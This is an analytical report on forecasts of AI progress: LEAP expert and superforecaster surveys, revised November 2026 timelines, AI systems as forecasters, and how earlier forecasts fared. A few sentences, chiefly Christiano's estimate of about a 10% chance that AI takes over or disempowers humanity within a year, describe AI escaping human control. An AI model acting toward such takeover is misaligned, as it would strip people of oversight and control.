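Evidence from inside AI companies is a weak guide to the years after 2027, so planners have to rely on judgement for that period. The largest collection of such judgements comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The Forecasting Research Institute published LEAP's recent long-range forecasts in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

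METR and the institute also ran a small pilot survey in 2025. The best-known large survey of AI researchers dates from 2023, when the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 of them.

Several prominent people published new forecasts in November 2026, soon after METR's report on Anthropic. Dwarkesh Patel explained his in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave his in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project talked to Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near.

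| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Horizon | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | by 2047 | 50% |
| Pilot experts | 2025 | Six years' growth in effective compute within two years | before 2029 | 20% |
| Pilot superforecasters | 2025 | Same | before 2029 | 8% |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | before 2100 | 80% |
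| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Same, assuming it happens before 2100 | by 2039 | 25% |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Same, assuming it happens before 2100 | by 2050 | 50% |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | by 2030 | 50% |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | by 2028 | 50% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | by 2050 | 62% |
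| LEAP experts and superforecasters | May–June 2026 | The US, UK or EU restricts an AI system's first public release on safety grounds | by 2030 | 50% |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | TED-AI, if nobody deliberately slows down | before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Patel | 13 November 2026 | AI at least matches the best human experts in every field | by 2030 | expected, no figure |
| Christiano | 16 November 2026 | Superintelligence, if development does not slow | within a year | about 33% |
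| Christiano | 16 November 2026 | AI takes over or disempowers humanity | within a year | about 10% |
| Mowshowitz | 18 November 2026 | SAR | in 2027 | somewhat under 50% |
| Kokotajlo | 27 November 2026 | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | before 2029 | over 50% |
| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Same | within three years | 10–20% |
| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Full automation | by 2040 | 50% |

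The forecasts are about different events, which explains some of the spread but not most of it. LEAP's definition of AGI (artificial general intelligence) requires AI to beat the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. TED-AI has to beat top experts, so it is if anything the harder target. The LEAP experts' answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (80% × 25%), whereas Lifland and colleagues put the probability of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. The LEAP experts answered six months before METR's report, and some have probably changed their minds since. Most of the remaining gap reflects disagreement about whether AI can keep speeding up its own development.

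### The panel and its three scenarios

At launch, LEAP had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. Twenty of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute added 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers it weights to match the US population. It plans to run the panel for three years and repeat many questions to see who changes their mind and, as the questions resolve, who was right.

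In the first wave, held in summer 2025, the institute described three possible levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. It told respondents to ignore adoption and to count a capability only if AI could deliver it about as reliably as a professional and for no more than a professional's salary.

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews at the level of a good PhD student but rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, resolve most customer complaints, and plan and book a week's family holiday. Household robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, but more slowly than most people. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops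 new cures for cancer on its own. The moderate scenario falls between these two.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the survey's slow scenario already includes a lot of progress. Someone who expected AI to stagnate still had to choose it, and the label "slow" may have pushed everyone's answers upwards. One of the report's authors replied that respondents only had to pick the closest match, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. This suggests that panelists disagreed about how much progress "slow" meant. Part of the scenario is now out of date, since AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

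### What the 23% meant

The institute asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, looking back from the end of 2030. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute first announced these figures as the chances of the scenarios themselves, which it had not asked for.

A predicted share of votes can differ greatly from a probability. Each of these invented beliefs leads to an expected share of 23% for the rapid scenario:

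| Belief about the vote at the end of 2030 | Chance that most panelists choose "rapid" |
|---|---|
| 23% chance that everyone chooses it, otherwise nobody does | 23% |
| 30% chance that 70% choose it, otherwise 3% do | 30% |
| Certainty that 23% choose it | 0% |

The original announcement was correct only for respondents who believed the panel would be unanimous and who answered with their average expectation. That belief is odd, because a panel that disagreed in 2025 about what AI could already do is unlikely to be unanimous in 2030. The post compares this to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

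The report's author defended asking panelists to predict a vote on the grounds that no objective test can settle which scenario the world most resembles, and a later vote lets the Forecasting Research Institute score and reward forecasts. That is a fair reason to ask the question, but it doesn't justify presenting the answers as probabilities. By early December 2025, after criticism in the post and from a forum writer called titotal, the institute had changed the wording in both its main report and *Introducing LEAP*. The corrected text says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario, whereas the withdrawn version gave a "23% chance of rapid progress".

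### Later forecasts from the same panel

The AGI question in the spring 2026 wave, which the institute published in June, also depends on a future vote but does not have this problem. The institute asked for the probability that more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system has to beat the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

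The median expert put the probability at 80%, and the median year at 2050 if it happens at all. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. People often drop the condition and report that experts expect AGI by 2050, but the answers imply only about a 40% chance by then. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057 if one draws a straight line between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065. (Multiplying medians in this way is only approximate, since different people may hold the middle position on each question.)

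The time-horizon answers are harder to reconcile. At the start of the survey, the longest 80% horizon on METR's tasks was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. That increase is 1.18 doublings in 255 days, or one every 216 days, almost exactly METR's original long-run rate. At that pace, the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. Yet the median expert gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, which implies that the doubling time would lengthen to more than three years after 2026.

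A few experts may have had reasons to expect such a sharp slowdown. More likely, many answered the two questions separately, using a trend for the first and a feeling about "reliable full-day work" for the second. The superforecasters' answers, 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2028, imply a milder slowdown, to a doubling every 20 months. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed.

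The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey wave from late 2025, in which experts and superforecasters mostly agreed. Where they differed, experts tended to predict more progress. By spring 2026, however, superforecasters' median forecast was earlier than experts' for both AGI and eight-hour tasks.

The institute also repeated a question about AI's overall effect on society by 2040, measured on the Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 on this scale is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. In nine months, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, and only from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public.

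Individual forecasts moved in both directions more than these averages show. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one level, and the rest stayed within one level of their first answer. The shift is real but small given how much METR's measurements rose over the same months.

### If AI could do the research

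In the pilot survey, shortly after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, METR and the institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters about a threefold speed-up in AI progress, and how their answers would change if AI reached certain research abilities by 2027.

They defined the speed-up as effective compute growing by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018. If it grew tenfold a year in those six years, it would have to grow a millionfold in two years, or a thousandfold a year. The last period that could count is 2027 and 2028. Even if the field moved at twice the old pace in those two years, it would make only four years' progress, two years short of the threshold.

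| Condition | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition brought superforecasters' estimates close to those of the experts, which hardly changed. METR concludes that seeing AI succeed at month-long projects would settle most of the disagreement. That is plausible for superforecasters, but it's strange that this evidence would barely affect the experts' estimates. Perhaps they already expected it, or thought that computing power would still limit progress. The experts did respond to another condition, and thought a threefold speed-up would be more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

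Neither group thought a score above the human level on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would be very informative, because many of their members already expected AI to achieve this by 2027. A forecast should change only when the evidence is surprising, so tests that everyone expects AI to pass are not very useful for updating forecasts.

The two groups disagreed much more about the effects. For each of the survey's four extreme events, which included a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap. The experts generally expected fast growth in effective compute to lead to AGI, and AGI to drastically change energy use. Many superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent that change. Both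 groups could therefore agree on how fast AI will improve and still give a government opposite advice about what to prepare for.

With eight experts, the median is the average of the two middle answers, so one person can move it. METR calls the results only suggestive. It chose the experts for their experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and only one had a doctorate in computer science.

### Forecasts revised in November 2026

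Christiano forecasts a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. The term here means systems much better than people at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of controlling. Christiano said the risk of takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher than 10% if developers pressed ahead without precautions that slowed them down.

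Patel's change of mind was larger. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By mid-November, Patel expected it by 2030 at the latest and plausibly by 2027. Besides AI's results in mathematics, Patel cites METR's report and the companies' own figures. Among OpenAI researchers, the top tenth of AI users increased their use of internal coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of summer to more than $7,000 a day by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

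Erdil had access to the same public evidence as Kokotajlo but gives an intelligence explosion a much lower probability. They disagree about the "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving itself on a fixed stock of chips and data long enough to fit ten years of progress into perhaps six months. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify high confidence in this, while Kokotajlo thinks a large acceleration will probably follow once AI research is fully automated.

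The two forecasts are closer than they appear. Erdil's upper figure of 20% is odds of one to four, and 50% is even odds, so Erdil would move from 20% to 50% after seeing evidence four times as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in one that isn't. Both forecasters said the difference was not huge and that either figure justified serious planning. Their horizons also differ slightly, because Erdil spoke of the next three years, while Patel summarized the same question as "before 2029".

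Erdil's predictions for 2027, which will be easier to check, include AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. A forecaster can therefore reject an imminent explosion and still expect remarkable AI progress that year.

Other sceptics have not published probabilities. Naam argues that the feedback loop is too weak. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who describes himself as a moderate, accepts in *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026) that thousands of agents now do fairly productive work at the leading companies, but he thinks the step from there to extinction risk "feels very religious". An average of published probabilities leaves out people like these, so it probably overstates how likely informed people think an explosion is.

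### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals on ordinary questions. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

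Individual professionals still have an edge. Four of the ten beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Adding more bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12 points. The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar tie in July on ForecastBench, its own test, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with a company that sells AI forecasts, but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

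Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report much weaker results in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They turned 4,760 scientific advances, published between January 2024 and March 2026, into questions for six general-purpose models. GPT-5.4 was the best at identifying the method behind an advance, choosing correctly from four options 79% of the time. But it was right only 49% of the time about whether an advance would happen at all, while answering "no" to every question would have scored 57%. Its predicted dates for advances were also 9.5 months too late on average.

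The yes-or-no result may be weak evidence about foresight. GPT-5.4 did no better on advances from before its training data ended, which it could have read about, than on later ones. The questions are also extremely specific. One concerned drugs that favor one step of a receptor's chemistry over another and strengthen morphine's pain relief in mice without worsening its side effects. The false versions differ from the true ones only in such details, so a model could fail these questions and still have a good sense of where a field is going.

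The forecasts' lateness is also partly a result of how the sample was chosen. Wu and colleagues could include only advances that had happened by March 2026. A forecaster who sensibly allowed for long delays would therefore seem to predict advances too late, because the ones that did take longer are missing. The study is a good reason not to assume that tournament results carry over to science, but its models are also older than the systems that tied with professionals this summer.

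Governments also need good conditional forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Specialists now expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind the best superforecasters. Conditional forecasts are slow to check because they can only be scored if their conditions come true. If conditions hold a fifth of the time, it takes about 500 questions to get 100 forecasts that can be scored.

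Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what a policy would do. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. But a world with rapid progress might also have weaker regulation or more rivalry between states, so slowing AI down would not necessarily reduce the risk by the full eight percentage points. One way to separate the causes is to make a separate forecast for every combination of the other factors, which for ten yes-or-no factors means 1,024 forecasts. That is too many for a human panel, but an AI system could produce them fairly cheaply.

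The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) publishes weekly AI-generated forecasts of catastrophic risk, some of them conditional on faster or slower AI progress. Nobody can rerun history to check the conditional forecasts, so the institute is also testing AI on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. Long-range forecasts have a further problem, because by the time anyone can score a forecast for 2050, nobody will be using the model that made it.

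Forecasts about AI may be a special case. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds that superforecasters underestimated recent progress more than AI experts did, so matching superforecasters on AI questions would be a modest achievement.

### What agreement among forecasters is worth

Small changes in a question's wording can shift forecasts more than years of news do. AI Impacts' respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116. Although the two questions aren't quite equivalent, it is hard to believe the difference justifies a 69-year gap. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* describes an even larger effect from 2023. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction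 by 2100 was 5% when the institute asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when it asked for odds and gave examples such as lightning strikes.

A forecast question's wording also determines which events count. Two days after a LEAP survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The suspension didn't count towards LEAP's 50% forecast because Anthropic had already released the models, although many people would call it a government restricting an AI release.

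Who is asked can also affect the forecasts. On LEAP's first three waves, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts. Pairs of groups differed significantly in 7.8% of comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 5%. That counts against the idea that AI company staff are simply hyping their product. But all four groups consist of people who agreed to spend three years forecasting AI. Lambert argues that the culture of the leading companies and of San Francisco amplifies any concern about AI, and recalls that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when expected. The November forecasts also have a selection effect, because people who didn't change their views after METR's report had less reason to write about it.

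The panel's experts also disagree a lot, which the medians don't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the total variation in forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. If those halves are variances, the spread for the whole panel is about 1.4 times (the square root of 2) as wide as a typical expert's own. A planner who consults only one expert will therefore get too narrow a range, even if that expert is honest about their uncertainty.

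Reliance on the same evidence is the most serious limit. If forecasters' errors are correlated, adding more forecasters soon stops helping:

equivalent number of independent forecasts = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Five forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, all 339 LEAP experts provide about as much as three. Nobody has measured these correlations for AI forecasts, but they are probably high among the November forecasters. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest influence on their new dates, and Patel's essay opens with it. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) describes how Olle Häggström shortened his timelines further after hearing Christiano on Patel's podcast. Mowshowitz thinks much of the movement was people catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI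 had been reporting for months, and wonders why so many reacted so strongly to a few points on one graph.

METR's charts had this influence before November as well. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), the AI Futures Project called the time-horizon trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding. It said it had moved its dates earlier that spring partly because METR had switched to a new set of tasks, a change that by itself made progress look faster. If the acceleration at Anthropic was mostly a one-time jump, the November forecasts will all have been too early for the same reason.

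## How earlier forecasts of AI progress turned out

It is too early to score the November forecasts, but many older ones can now be checked. Nearly every group underestimated AI's progress on test scores. Cautious forecasters were more accurate about jobs, economic growth and public opinion.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament with 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to come due. On four of them, AI reached a level by mid-2025 that both groups had thought unlikely:

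| Result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1 (the product of one column divided by the product of the other). But better language models contributed to all four, and if the four should count as one result, the odds are only about 3 to 1.

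Both groups overestimated progress in some other technologies. Machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it is. The tournament therefore doesn't support a general rule that experts underestimate new technology.

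Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat the rule. Many questions concerned quantities that change slowly, which gave the rule some advantage.

### Forecasts for 2025

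Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe a survey of 421 people that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. Epoch AI compared the forecasts with the results a year later:

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
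| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

This is a much better record than the tournament's, but the respondents were unusual. Most had found the survey through the newsletter and X posts of the AI Digest, which ran it. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. But those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected them later.

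Respondents made their largest error on Cybench, a set of professional hacking puzzles, where they underestimated the best score. Some pointed to the test's difficulty but did not extrapolate from past scores. Many also thought that companies would avoid reporting high scores because these would bring more scrutiny. Respondents overestimated the best score on SWE-bench Verified. They argued that reasoning models suit coding, that companies optimise for this test and that scores rise fast in the middle of the range. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were correct and is still slightly puzzled that the best score stopped at 81%.

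The survey's respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high" during 2025, which it did. Many had argued, apparently correctly, that models would struggle to devise truly new threats, but OpenAI's rule also covered meaningful help to people with only basic training. A separate study by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) similarly found that in early 2025 AI crossed a biosecurity threshold that most experts had not expected it to reach before 2030.

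### Forecasts for 2026

Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and in October 2026 compared its forecasts, including personal ones, with what had happened.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
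| Share of work done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most panelists about AI progress on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, but still badly underestimated it. Todd's forecast of a six-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 looked on track in October.

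The hard part of the programming test had only 15 problems, so luck could noticeably affect the scores. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's report, the top four models had each solved one problem when the panel answered in late 2025, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 then solved five, or 33%. The median expert had expected 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about one time in twenty, so luck could explain part of that jump. Luck is very unlikely to explain Todd's figure of 53%, or eight problems.

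Even good forecasters had trouble predicting the pace of AI progress. Cotra placed third of the 421 people in the survey about 2025. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls forecasting in mid-January 2026 that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Within weeks, METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by March Cotra expected more than 100 hours. The horizon reported for recent systems in November was about 40 hours, which matches the 80th percentile of the January forecast but is well below the March one. However, METR had changed its tasks, and the year isn't quite over.

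Some bolder forecasts did well. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, gave a 90% chance that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with a 50% success rate by March 2027, and Opus 4.6 passed that mark about two months after they wrote. They also gave a 60% chance that AI would outperform most trained human forecasters by November 2026, and contrasted this with the sceptical newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, which predicted that it would take at least a decade. Alexander reports that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions.

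### A Millennium Prize problem, 28 years early

AI researchers made the largest error. In December 2024, more than 1,000 who had published at top conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar award. Their median estimate was about 2054, according to Todd. OpenAI's agents solved one such problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

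The researchers' forecast did not improve with more time and evidence. In the 2023 survey, the corresponding answer was 27 years, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The estimate had moved slightly later during a year in which AI improved quickly. An unrepresentative sample doesn't easily explain the error either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. That bias should have made the date too early.

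Seventeen forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) came closer, with a median of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030. The question also requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so their estimate partly reflects how long journals take to publish.

A few people expected the breakthrough too soon. *2025 in AI predictions*, by jessicata, records that in 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. That prediction counts as false, but the breakthrough came only about nine months after its deadline. Someone who planned by McLau's date would have been far better prepared than someone who planned by the survey's. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians would probably emerge within a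 year. The AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed Schmidt's forecast as "pure fantasy".

### *AI 2027* and the company leaders

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, mostly erred in the opposite direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its numerical predictions with events and found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of actual progress matched about eight months in the scenario. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%, depending on which metrics they included and how they averaged them.

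Some of the increase may come from a change in which predictions they graded. The August version leaves out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which include one of the clearest misses. The scenario predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by then, but the best score was 74.5%. The result also depends on the averaging method. In February, averaging over categories gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%.

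A single figure for the pace of progress also hides large differences between predictions. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. By September 2026 the gap had widened. Anthropic's revenue was around $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the largest AI company in the scenario. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The group's biggest error was its forecast of public attention to AI. The Chinese government also does not appear to have merged the country's AI projects, which happens in mid-2026 in the scenario.

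*AI 2027* described the single course of events its writers thought most likely, in which milestones came earlier than in their median forecasts. For example, the scenario had a superhuman coder in 2027, while Lifland's median forecast was 2030. The writers' forecasts could therefore be well judged even if the scenario proves somewhat too fast.

Company leaders have also tended to predict progress too early. Todd suggests as a rule of thumb that whatever they said would happen in six months actually took six to 18. Dario Amodei said in early 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. jessicata judges that this had proved false by September 2025, though commenters disagree about whether Amodei meant lines of code or useful work. Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 was also mostly false.

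*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, lists only one of five settled predictions as having come true by August. One of the misses was Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. But the site collects the most prominent predictions, and people who make bold claims about the next year mostly expect a lot from AI. Its 20% hit rate is a good reason to distrust headlines but weak evidence about forecasters in general. Sceptics have also made correct predictions, such as Marcus's that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

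### Sales, jobs and public opinion

Some forecasts of AI's effects were too high and others too low. The survey about 2025 had a median forecast of $16 billion for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, about half the actual $30.4 billion. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI calculates that this was not the main cause of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

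The same forecasters overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Those who had forecast more than 5% often expected that job losses would alarm voters.

Cautious forecasters predicted that jobs and growth would have changed little by now, and they were right. They deserve only modest credit, because Todd and most other forecasters predicted the same, including many who expected AI to improve fast, so the result doesn't show whose view of AI is better. A forecaster can expect gains in test scores years too late and still be right about GDP. A government that revises its estimate of AI's abilities therefore needs separate evidence before it revises its estimate of unemployment.

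### Why forecasters were too slow

In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a rate halfway between the old one and the new one, and attributes many of the early misses to this. Cotra did something similar a year later. The long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra raised this to 24 in case the newer trend was real. A five-hour time horizon grows to about 35 hours in a year if it doubles every 131 days, and to 86 hours if it doubles every 89 days.

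A forecast midway between two plausible trends is reasonable, but it will probably be wrong whichever trend holds. A wide interval reflects the uncertainty better, but people are bad at giving one. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) asked respondents for ranges they were 90% sure contained the true answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right.

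Another cause was that Todd judged gains in scores by percentage points. Near the bottom of the S-shaped curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a gain in ability as a rise from 10% to 20%. He had been treating the rise from 2% to 4% more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 40.7% during 2025. Repeating that gain in percentage points would give 79% at the end of 2026, while repeating the gain in ability would give 96%. The actual score had reached 94% by September 2026. However, the forecast based on ability is sensitive to its starting point. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 24% in December 2024, and measuring the 2025 gain from that score would have given a forecast of only 60%.

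Forecasters also expected new tests to stay hard for AI. FrontierMath's problems are extremely difficult, and Todd did not expect systems to master them so soon. Todd also thought there might be a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and having a new idea, so Todd gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027. Neither assumption included an estimate of how many years the difficulty would delay AI, though both sounded sensible and many mathematicians would have agreed with them.

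### How much correction the record supports

Many forecasts of AI progress have been too slow, but many of these misses share a cause, so they are weaker grounds for adjusting every forecast than their number suggests. Scores on FrontierMath, Cybench and LiveCodeBench Pro rose in the same two years as the time horizon, largely because of reasoning models. A dozen forecasts that missed this one development should therefore count as closer to one error than to twelve.

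Many forecasters have also corrected themselves already. Experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel raised their estimates of AI's effect on society between summer 2025 and spring 2026, and Todd had stopped making the first two mistakes by the end of 2025. Adjusting these updated forecasts for past errors would count the same evidence twice.

This second error can be large. In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert's forecast implied that time horizons would double every 216 days, but they have recently doubled about every 110 days. A planner might conclude that AI moves twice as fast as forecasters say, and so halve their doubling times. Halving the spring forecast's doubling time gives 108 days, which roughly matches the recent trend. But if a forecaster already assumes 110 days, halving gives 55, and the time horizon then grows a hundredfold in a year instead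 of tenfold.

Forecasters who have recently underestimated AI progress sometimes go on to overestimate it. After o3 raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7%, the survey's respondents expected it to rise another 16 percentage points by the end of 2025, but it rose nine. Todd, who had underestimated progress on both benchmarks, forecast $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of 2026 and now thinks that may be too high.

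The wrong forecasts are also mostly about work that a program can check. The researchers whose forecast for a Millennium Prize problem was off by 28 years also predicted, in 2023, that AI would need 17 years to be able to physically wire a new house. Their error in mathematics is only a weak reason to doubt that date, because a robot can't practise on millions of houses whose wiring is checked automatically.

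Accuracy over a year or two is an even poorer guide to the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 2022 tournament questions that came due and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. The tournament's next large batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

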